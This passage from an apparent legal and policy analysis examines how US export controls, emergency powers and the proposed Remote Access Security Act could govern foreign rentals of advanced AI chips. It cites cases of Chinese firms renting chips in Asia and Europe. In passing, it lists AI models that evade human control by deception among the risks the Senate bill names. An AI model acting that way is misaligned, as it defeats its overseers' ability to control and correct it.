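The last variation keeps the same customer but changes what the provider sends. If the Malaysian company emails the Chinese engineers a program that is subject to the EAR, it has reexported that program from Malaysia to China. Whether it needs a licence depends on the program's classification. A simple login tool would probably not need one, while software for designing advanced chips might. A provider can also export by accident. An article in the National Law Review warned that some cloud platforms place software in the memory of the user's computer to make the service run faster, perhaps without the user noticing. The provider may also be exporting technology if its engineers teach the customer unpublished techniques for getting the best performance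 from the servers.

These rules gave BIS some control over what accompanied a rental but little over the rental itself, because a provider could keep renting out the chips if it stopped sending the program or used a publicly available one.

### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement about training AI models. In it, BIS relied on existing controls on weapons and military intelligence and tried to extend their practical effect to data centres.

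According to Mondaq's summary of the statement, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated supplying advanced chips or services to an IaaS provider as a red flag if the provider would train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, because the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training a model that might support such uses. The guidance covered both shipments of chips and support from US persons, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

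A red flag does not by itself mean that a seller needs a licence. A seller supplying the Malaysian company would have had to ask who the Chinese customer was and what the model was for. It could go ahead if the answers pointed to an ordinary product, such as a shopping assistant, but needed a licence if they pointed to a weapons laboratory, as it would have before the guidance.

A general-purpose model can serve both civilian and military purposes. A developer may train a chatbot with no military plans, and an army may adopt the model a year later. In its May 2025 statement, BIS left the seller to judge each case. It could instead have argued that any advanced Chinese model carries a high probability of military use, much as it had argued in 2022 about advanced chips made in China.

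According to The National Law Review, BIS also directed exporters' attention to data centres of more than 10 megawatts. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most about 10 kilowatts. The 125 servers in the Malaysian example would therefore use little more than 1 megawatt before cooling, so a rental of that size was unlikely to stand out.

The threat of being added to the Entity List was probably the strongest part of the guidance for foreign providers, because BIS could list a company even if it was not a US person and the rental was not an export. A Malaysian cloud company on the list could lose its supply of American chips. But BIS would be acting against individual companies after the fact, and the threat concerned AI models that could support weapons or military intelligence, so a provider that rented chips to a Chinese retailer faced much less risk.

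### Conditions attached to the hardware

When exporting the chips required a license, BIS could control their remote use more directly by setting license conditions on who could log in.

Export rules had long restricted who could use a computer after export. A licence exception for computers, known as APP, let companies ship certain machines abroad without an individual licence. One condition was that no nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria could use the machines, in person or remotely. The 2009 advisory opinion confirmed that such restrictions still applied to a computer even if its owner used it to provide a service that was not subject to the EAR.

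BIS then nearly removed the restriction for cloud computing. The company that had asked for the opinion explained that cloud software shifts work between machines to use free capacity, so nobody could tell whether a particular user was on a computer shipped under the licence exception. BIS agreed that this made the restriction impractical and said it did not apply when users might be on several systems and their access to each could not be distinguished. That reasoning fits a modern AI data centre less well, because a developer who trains a large model typically reserves particular servers for weeks and the provider knows which ones.

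BIS used such conditions more extensively in the January 2026 rule that eased sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the easier review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it required exporters to make a series of certifications. Several of these concerned people who would never touch the chips:

- The exporter had to confirm that military and military-intelligence users, and companies on the Entity List, would not get remote access.
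- It had to obtain the buyer's "know your customer" procedures for screening such users out and submit them to BIS.
- It had to list any intended IaaS users who were located in, or had their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- If the buyer rented out the chips, the exporter had to verify that the buyer or its IaaS customers would not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

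The exporter also had to verify that barred parties would not get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. This requirement went beyond rented computing power. For example, a Chinese cloud company could not train a model on licensed H200s and then let a listed company use it over the internet.

BIS could write these conditions without deciding whether a rental was an export, because sending an H200 to Shanghai is an export on any reading and BIS could refuse it altogether. It cited its power to license exports and the general clause that allows other necessary action. Breaking a licence's terms is an offence under the Act even if the same conduct would otherwise be lawful. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications, though much of the information had to come from the buyer in China.

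In its January 2026 rule, BIS called the people who rent the chips "remote end users". If a renter is an end user, renting to a new customer might change the end user and so count as an in-country transfer. The phrase is only slight evidence for that view, because BIS used it to describe what an applicant had to disclose and did not amend its definition of a transfer.

BIS could impose conditions only where it required a licence or offered a conditional exception. In 2026, a Chinese data centre that bought H200s for use in Shanghai had to disclose its Chinese renters and screen out military ones. But the Malaysian company could buy H100s without a licence, so it had no licence conditions to meet, and the Chinese company could rent from it without appearing on any list of renters. If BIS had required a licence for Malaysia, it could have imposed the same terms there.

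### Whether the existing law was enough

Most people who commented publicly thought that BIS's tools left a gap, but they disagreed about whether it was in the regulations, which BIS could fix with a new rule, or in the Act, which only Congress could change. The three advisory opinions do not settle this. BIS wrote them before Congress passed ECRA, and it explained what its regulations covered but not how far a statute would have allowed it to go.

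Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, attributed the gap to the existing export control statute. Latham & Watkins quotes him as saying that companies could train models on advanced chips remotely and that "the Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority to require a license". McCormick had a reason to call current law inadequate because he was promoting a bill, but the statute's text supports him to some extent, since a rental is not plainly an export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item. Freshfields gave the same explanation for the lack of control over cloud computing.

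BIS seems to have shared this view for a time. According to WilmerHale, it advocated for the bill, apparently because it believed it could not regulate remote access without a change in the statute. But an agency may also support a bill to put its powers beyond dispute, so BIS's support is not an admission that it lacked authority over remote access.

In November 2026, BIS took the contrary view that existing law already covered some rentals. It said in the preamble to its new rule that the headquarters requirement applied if a covered company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. On that reading, the sale of the 1,000 H100s needed a licence from the start, provided that the seller knew about the Chinese customer, because that customer planned to rent all of them. If it had planned to rent only 400, the sale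 would not have met the test. BIS told companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

The National Law Review treated this as a surprise, since BIS was in effect telling companies that an apparently lawful business had been breaking the rules since 2023. The 2023 regulation contained no 50% test and did not expressly mention rentals, so a provider could reasonably have concluded that BIS had not yet regulated them.

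BIS's reading still has some merit. People buy things for others to use, and a data centre that one Chinese company reserves in full is arguably built for that company. The reading also fits the aim BIS had stated in 2023. It is most convincing when the seller knew of the arrangement beforehand, and much less convincing when a data centre has dozens of customers and one of them happens to use 51% of the capacity.

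Even on that reading, the requirement applied to the supply of chips. It did not make a rental an export, and it did not affect any covered company that rented half or less of a data centre. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that the new rule would keep companies from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing, and in the rule it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Both descriptions suggest that BIS also thought the older requirements did not cover some rentals.

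## Emergency powers and other laws that reach services

In 2021 the US government began trying to regulate who rents American servers, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) rather than export control law. IEEPA had kept export controls in force for most of the years between 1994 and 2018. During a declared emergency, it lets the President restrict many kinds of foreign transaction, including services, whereas the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers services only in special cases.

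### How IEEPA works

Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, trace the statute (IEEPA) to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress passed to control commerce with wartime enemies. In the 1970s, congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress then placed new limits on the President's emergency powers through the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and, later, IEEPA.

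To use IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President may use IEEPA only against that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The President must also report to Congress immediately and then every six months, and decide each year whether to extend the emergency.

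These limits have not restrained Presidents much. Congress can end an emergency only through a joint resolution, which the President can veto. It did not try to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023. By January 2024 Presidents had declared 69 IEEPA emergencies, and 39 were still in force. The oldest dates from 1979, when Iran took American embassy staff hostage.

Once an emergency exists, the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* allows the President to "regulate", "prohibit" or take other action on activities such as the use, transfer and export of property, and "transactions involving" it. A foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, and either the property or the person dealing with it must be subject to US jurisdiction. The statute does not define "property" or say how large the foreign interest must be.

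If a Chinese company rents servers in Texas from an American cloud provider, the chips never leave Texas, so it is hard to call the rental an export under ECRA. IEEPA does not require an export. The Chinese company's payment is property in which a foreign national has an interest, and so, arguably, is its contractual right to use the servers. The provider is plainly subject to US jurisdiction. If the rental formed part of the threat in a declared emergency, the President could prohibit it.

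Congress exempted some subjects from this power:

- personal communications that transfer nothing of value;
- donations, such as food and medicine, to relieve human suffering, unless the President makes certain findings;
- transactions that are ordinarily part of travel;
- imports and exports of information and "informational materials", whatever their format.

The exemption for information matters most for computing. Renting processors does not look like exporting information, but the provider sends results back to the customer, who could argue that a ban on the rental indirectly restricts that exchange. The argument is stronger for software as a service (SaaS) such as a chatbot, whose answers are text. The exemption does not protect information that export control law restricts for national security reasons, which would weaken the argument for some technical data. Congress's examples of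 what is exempt, which include microfilm and CD-ROMs, give little guidance on data centres.

### Two orders on cloud accounts

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for theft and espionage, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also provided for "special measures" that would let the department restrict or ban accounts for foreign persons involved in cyberattacks, or for whole countries where many such persons operated.

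President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, a broad order on AI, extended the plan to AI training. Under it, US providers would have to tell the government when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers and reported training runs.

### The proposal of January 2024

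The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program, much as banks do. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have had to collect the same information about anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it. If the customer or any of these people was foreign, the provider would have had to verify their identities.

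Providers could have chosen how to verify customers as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. They would have had to plan for cases in which they could not form that belief, such as by refusing the account. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in the policy archive AGORA, reproduces the proposed text, which also required foreign customers to state where they would use the service from. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used the account.

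Providers would have had to report AI training when they knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a model of the kind described in the 2023 order. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as in the export regulations. Providers would have had to identify the customer and disclose the training run. BIS did not say how large a model had to be, but it planned to publish the technical conditions later and suggested that they might include the amount of computing power used in training.

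Providers that broke the rule would have faced IEEPA's penalties, which for wilful violations are the same as ECRA's.

Unlike a licence requirement, the proposal would have let a training run continue once the provider had reported it. If a Chinese retailer had rented servers in Texas to train a large model, the government would have learned of the project but could not have stopped it merely because the customer was Chinese. To impose a special measure, the department would have needed reasonable grounds to link the customer or its country to cyberattacks.

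The rule also covered only part of the market. BIS estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure included every American telecommunications reseller, although BIS thought that most of them did not sell cloud services. The rule would have applied to a US provider's foreign branches, but to its foreign subsidiaries only if they resold American services and so counted as foreign resellers. A Malaysian company that rented out its own chips from its own data centre would have had no duties under the rule.

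### Objections, and where the proposal stands

BIS had asked for comments in September 2021, before it wrote the proposal, and received 21. Most commenters who discussed costs expected them to be substantial. Some thought skilled hackers would get past identity checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. Commenters also asked BIS to respect European and Californian privacy law. BIS responded by letting providers adapt their programs to their size and risks, dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and offering exemptions to providers with strong security practices.

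These changes did not satisfy the industry. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "grave concerns" and "fatal flaws", and predicted harm to companies, users' privacy and ultimately national security. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the aim of keeping hackers off American servers but argued that the measures would not work.

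Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were more favourable, calling customer identification an important step despite its limitations. But they urged BIS not to introduce monitoring of AI models until allies had agreed to complementary rules. Waiting makes sense because a developer that wants to keep a training run secret can rent from a provider in a country that requires no report. An American rule on its own might therefore drive customers away from American companies and reveal little.

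On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had instructed BIS to require training reports and set obligations for foreign resellers. The customer identification plan survived in principle because it came from Trump's 2021 order. His notice of 24 March 2026 continuing the 2015 emergency still listed the 2021 order among the steps taken to address that emergency.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year described the three most important rules BIS planned, and customer identification was not among them. This is only weak evidence that BIS has dropped the idea, since the list left out less important rules. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule in which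 BIS did call for checks on data centres' customers, but BIS relied on ECRA for that rule.

### Sanctions and supply chains

The Treasury Department uses IEEPA to run most American sanctions. Presidents first aimed these at foreign governments, but Casey and colleagues found that presidents increasingly used them against individuals and groups, including terrorists and hackers. When the Treasury blocks a company, Americans generally may not do business with it, so an American provider may not rent it servers, whatever chips they contain. Sanctions on a whole country, such as Iran, can also ban most goods and services.

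Sanctions therefore already restrict rented computing power, but only for the people and places they name. The United States has no such sanctions on China as a whole, so an American provider can serve a Chinese AI company that the Treasury has not listed. Blocking that company would also cut off its ordinary purchases and its access to American banks, which is severe if the aim is only to deny it advanced chips. The Treasury could impose a narrower ban, because IEEPA lets the President regulate particular transactions without blocking everything a company does.

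The Commerce Department has a separate power over information and communications technology and services under Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, which also relies on IEEPA. The department can prohibit or set conditions on the purchase, import or use of technology supplied by companies owned or controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia. According to Perkins Coie's *Department Of Commerce Adopts Final Rule Restricting Tech And Telecom Supply Chain* (2025), BIS finalized its procedures in December 2024 and had already turned to specific technologies such as connected vehicles and drones.

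This power covers services, but it concerns what Americans receive from abroad. The department could use it against a Chinese cloud company that stores American customers' personal data. It is poorly suited to an American or Malaysian company that rents chips to a Chinese developer, because the Chinese company is then the customer and the supposed danger is what it learns to build.

### The ruling on tariffs

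In 2025 President Trump became the first President to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and his tariffs included a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Small businesses and twelve states sued and won in the lower courts, but those courts suspended their decisions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the tariffs remained in effect until the Supreme Court ruled.

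In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties, and that Congress grants the power to impose them explicitly when it wants to. It added that IEEPA also lets the President "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. If "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.

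The Court did not decide how far the power over imports otherwise extends, and it did not consider services or cloud computing. Its reasoning is fairly favourable to a ban on rentals. The majority described the nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave prohibiting transactions as an example. An order forbidding an American company to rent servers to a Chinese one fits that description. A charge on each rental would be much harder to defend, because it would raise revenue.

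Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power. They cited the tariffs' novelty and enormous economic effects. A cloud company could make a similar argument against a worldwide ban on renting out advanced chips. But the other three found the ordinary meaning of the statute sufficient, and the three who relied on the doctrine gave great weight to Congress's control of taxation. The ruling is therefore a weak precedent against a ban on transactions, which IEEPA expressly allows.

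### How far IEEPA could reach

Any control on rentals would have to address a declared emergency. The 2015 emergency concerns cyberattacks, which is why the 2024 proposal covered only AI models that could assist them. A Chinese company that trains a shopping assistant may have nothing to do with hacking. To restrict its access to chips, the President would have to link such training to the cyber threat or rely on an emergency that covers it, declaring a new one if necessary. Congress has rarely challenged emergencies, so this requirement is mostly a formality.

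Jurisdiction is a greater difficulty. IEEPA reaches American providers, but a Malaysian provider with no American owners or staff is not obviously a person "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The government could argue that the American chips in the provider's data centre are property subject to US jurisdiction. This has some support, because BIS's limits on reexports by foreign companies rested on IEEPA for most of the period before ECRA. But those limits covered goods that moved between countries, whereas a rule on rentals would govern how a foreign owner uses a machine that stays where it is. IEEPA's list of activities includes "use", so the argument is plausible, but it would extend American power over foreign businesses further.

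Companies would also find it easier to challenge a rule issued under IEEPA in court, because ECRA exempts BIS's rules from the usual provisions for judicial review and IEEPA has no similar exemption.

Controls that depend on an executive order may not last, because a later President can revoke the order without Congress. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months, and the duty to report foreign training runs never took effect.

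## The Remote Access Security Act and the case for a new statute

Because the duty to report foreign training runs never took effect, the US government has no complete record of which foreign companies rent advanced chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, wrote that cloud providers do not give figures on these rentals to the public or, as far as King knew, to the government. Outsiders rely mainly on journalists' reports and officials' accusations, which are good evidence that Chinese companies have rented thousands of controlled chips in other countries but leave the total very uncertain.

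### Rentals in Asia and Europe

In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The B200 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US controls stop Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) identified the provider as Datasection in a letter to Senate leaders.

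In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a smaller case, in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity, which they have reserved under contracts of five to seven years.

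The Financial Times found that iFlytek, an AI company under US sanctions for human rights violations, had also gained access to banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

The evidence on Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is more contested. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are also Blackwells. He also alleged that the company had used similar hardware in Thailand, potentially to train its models. Moonshot had not responded publicly when Hamit (2026) reported the allegations in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

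Later that year Moonshot looked for Blackwell capacity in Europe, according to four anonymous sources cited by CNBC. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), which summarises the report, says one source described clusters of 8,000 chips or more. Two said that Moonshot mainly wanted to run its model for users, while a third said it was also interested in training. None said that it had closed a deal. One source described a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer. Providers and their lenders ask for such terms to protect themselves in case Washington bans these rentals.

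That risk soon became real. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week the Commerce Department announced its November 2026 rule, according to *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* in The Information.

### Renting and suspected smuggling

Smugglers, unlike companies that rent out their own chips, hide the chips' real destination and ship them to people who could not lawfully buy them. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. A law on remote access would do little about those chips, because their users already have them.

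Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot covers both buying and renting servers. If Moonshot bought the GB300 servers, the seller needed a licence, because Moonshot is a covered company. If it only rented time on someone else's servers in Thailand, the rental was probably lawful.

The Singapore company Megaspeed also presents both possibilities. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba, NextShark reported in *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry, NDTV Profit reported in *Alibaba's $4.2 Bn Deal Lands Its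 Singapore Unit On US Blacklist*.

US investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its equipment on to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November 2026.

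On 23 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List. Anyone sending them an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would help divert advanced chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred. Alibaba called Apex's listing erroneous.

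BIS took this step under its existing powers. For suspected smuggling, the government already has the law it needs, and its difficulty lies in gathering evidence and deciding to act. The case for a new statute therefore rests mainly on the rentals that need no deception. (BIS has since argued that some of the chip sales behind the largest rentals also needed a licence.)

### How much computing power

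In May 2026, King tried to estimate upper and lower limits on the computing power that Chinese companies rent, measured in H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the main chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American AI developers use left about 11 million, and examining the remaining smaller buyers reduced this to about 9 million that anyone could rent. The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies rented all of them, which is very unlikely.

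The lower figure, 670,000, comes from press reports of particular rentals. King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The figure could be too high, because a reported contract may fall through, as Moonshot's did in Indonesia, or too low, because journalists may have missed some deals.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that even the lower figure would raise China's access to advanced computing power by about 60%. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million rented H100-equivalents, which would mean an increase of at least 80%.

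In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst estimated that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the needs of its AI industry. A colleague had reached nearly the same number from the supply of chips, and the two compared results only after finishing. The analyst warned that both estimates could still be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### What the bill would change

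The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. Congress would then not have to decide whether renting remote use of a chip is a kind of export. It would also not have to redefine "item", because chips already count as items under ECRA.

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsors the House bill, H.R. 2683, with Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed on 12 January 2026, defines remote access by six elements:

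- there is an item subject to US jurisdiction under the Act;
- a foreign person gets access to it;
- the access runs through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- the user is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent";
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

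The Malaysian company's rental of 1,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing easily meets the first four. The provider's nationality does not matter, so the bill avoids the doubt about jurisdiction that a rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would face. The House definition also covers chips inside the United States, so BIS could control a rental in Texas as well.

The main limit on this power is that the Secretary must first make a finding of risk. Until then, using the chip from abroad is not legally "remote access", and BIS cannot regulate it on that basis. But "could pose" is a low threshold, and because the finding concerns "the use of the item", the Secretary could probably make one finding for a whole class of chips instead of judging each customer. The bill would also keep ECRA's exemption from most judicial review, which would make a weak finding hard to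 challenge in court.

The state-of-mind language gives innocent users some protection. If a researcher in Seoul rented ordinary servers and the provider moved the work to a controlled chip without telling anyone, the researcher would have no reason to suspect this and would fall outside the definition. A company that should have checked which chips it was renting would probably count as negligent. The House did not say whether the provider's state of mind also matters. For criminal cases, it kept the Act's existing standard, so prosecutors would still have to prove a wilful violation.

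The House bill defines remote access and adds it to most of the provisions that already apply to exports. Remote access would become one of the things the President "shall control" under section 4812 of title 50, and the controls would apply regardless of the underlying transaction. BIS could require licences for remote access and attach conditions, such as identity checks on customers. It could also tell a particular company that it needs a licence, as it told Nvidia in 2022.

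A provider that knowingly broke the rules could face the Act's penalties, with the same fines and prison terms as a chip smuggler. The bill would also let the Secretary bar an offender from remotely using controlled items or providing remote access to them. Such a bar could be worse than a fine for a company whose whole business is renting out advanced chips.

The bill would not itself prohibit any rentals, because BIS would first have to write rules. BIS would have to keep one House committee and one Senate committee informed about the risk it was addressing, its method and the likely economic effects, but it would not need their approval. Section 1758, the process for emerging technologies, would not change. If the agencies identified a new technology under that section, the duty to control it would still cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

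### The House and Senate texts

Republican senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) uses the same basic method but would give BIS a much narrower power.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
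| Users | Any foreign person | People, companies and governments tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| User's state of mind | At least negligent | Not part of the definition |
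| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The most important difference between the House and Senate texts may be their tests of risk. The House text would let BIS act on a forecast, while the Senate text would require the Secretary to find that use of the item had already demonstrated a serious risk through software. The Senate examples include AI models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to obtain, automated cyberattacks, models that evade human control by deception, and surveillance meant to undermine human rights. The words "such as" leave room for other examples, but a rule against renting H100s to a developer of shopping assistants would be harder to justify under the Senate test.

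The House version could affect many more people than the Senate version. BIS could use it to control a British university's use of American servers, or the use of a machine in Oregon by an Indian engineer in Texas. BIS would not have to go that far, but the limit would depend on the Secretary's judgement. The Senate version covers companies located in the listed countries, such as a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary, and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. It covers only four of the 22 countries in the D:5 group, which BIS uses for its headquarters requirement.

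IAPS argues that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow, because a developer can also train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. The chips and the resulting model may be the same as under infrastructure as a service. IAPS wants the definition to include platform as a service and managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would keep the Senate's limit to items on the control list.

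This criticism seems right about training, because a provider could otherwise escape the law by managing more of the software itself. The word "operate" is riskier because many companies sell access to a model that customers operate through a simple web interface, and the amendment could cover these companies if read loosely.

The House text already appears to cover software as a service, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reads it that way in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A foreign user of an American chatbot uses a program, and indirectly the chips that run it, over a network. The Secretary could in principle find that this use poses a serious risk and require a licence. IAPS thinks the House text may thus give BIS power over access to American AI models, and over chip-design programs used online.

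The government has already come close to claiming such a power. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the controls for military intelligence and did not make clear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export. Anthropic shut off access to the models, apparently because it read the letter as covering online use. IAPS suggests that Congress should use the bill to define what BIS may do about online access to models, so that the government relies less on powers poorly suited to the problem.

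### Arguments for controlling remote access

Supporters of the bill first argue that the law should be consistent. The United States refuses to let Tencent buy 15,000 Blackwell chips but did not stop it from using 15,000 in Japan. Sen. McCormick's office, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), argued that if the government may prohibit the export of a technology, it should be able to control remote access to it.

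Unlike an owner, a renter cannot resell a chip or put it in a drone, and Tan accepts that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical access. But rented chips are enough to train a leading AI model or analyse intelligence. Since BIS restricted chip sales partly to keep Chinese companies from training such models, consistency is a strong argument for restricting rentals for that purpose too.

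Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in its letter that civilian AI in China quickly finds military uses. It cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese army's AI contracts, in which close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership. The study is good evidence that the army buys from such companies, but it does not establish that the army has bought a model trained on rented American chips. The letter also cites an American official who said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had supported military and intelligence operations.

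The case for a statute is also commercial. American companies have spent billions of dollars developing their models, and Chinese rivals that rent the same chips may catch up sooner and sell more cheaply. Tan also argues that if Chinese companies could not rent Blackwells, permission to buy somewhat weaker chips would be worth more to Beijing in negotiations.

The H200 record gives that last argument mixed support. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Easy access to better chips abroad may help explain China's lack of interest. But Beijing was also blocking H200 imports to protect its own chip industry, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.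 It might have done so even if Chinese companies could not rent chips abroad.

A statute would also settle whether BIS has the authority to control remote access. Supporters disagree about how weak its existing authority is. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) asserts that BIS has no authority to require a licence for remote training. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims, more cautiously, that ECRA "does not explicitly authorize" it.

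### Arguments against, and replies

Renting out a chip leaves the United States with some control that it loses when the chip is sold. Cloud providers have the technical means to monitor their customers' work, though they generally choose not to. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence from American providers about foreigners abroad. If Chinese developers rent American servers, intelligence agencies may learn what they are building, and the agencies would lose that opportunity under a ban.

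This argument is much weaker for foreign providers, which own many of the data centres at issue. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because they know American agencies can watch them more easily inside it. The bill might even increase what the government knows, since BIS could require providers to report rentals as a condition of licensing them.

A provider can also cut off a renter at any time. This matters little to a developer that has finished training, because it can copy the model's weights and leave. It matters more to a company that needs rented chips every day to answer its users' requests, which is mostly why Moonshot wanted chips in Europe. But the US government needs some legal power over the rental to order a Japanese or Malaysian provider to close an account. Critics who value the ability to cut off Chinese customers therefore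 have a reason to support the statute, even if they would not want BIS to use it yet.

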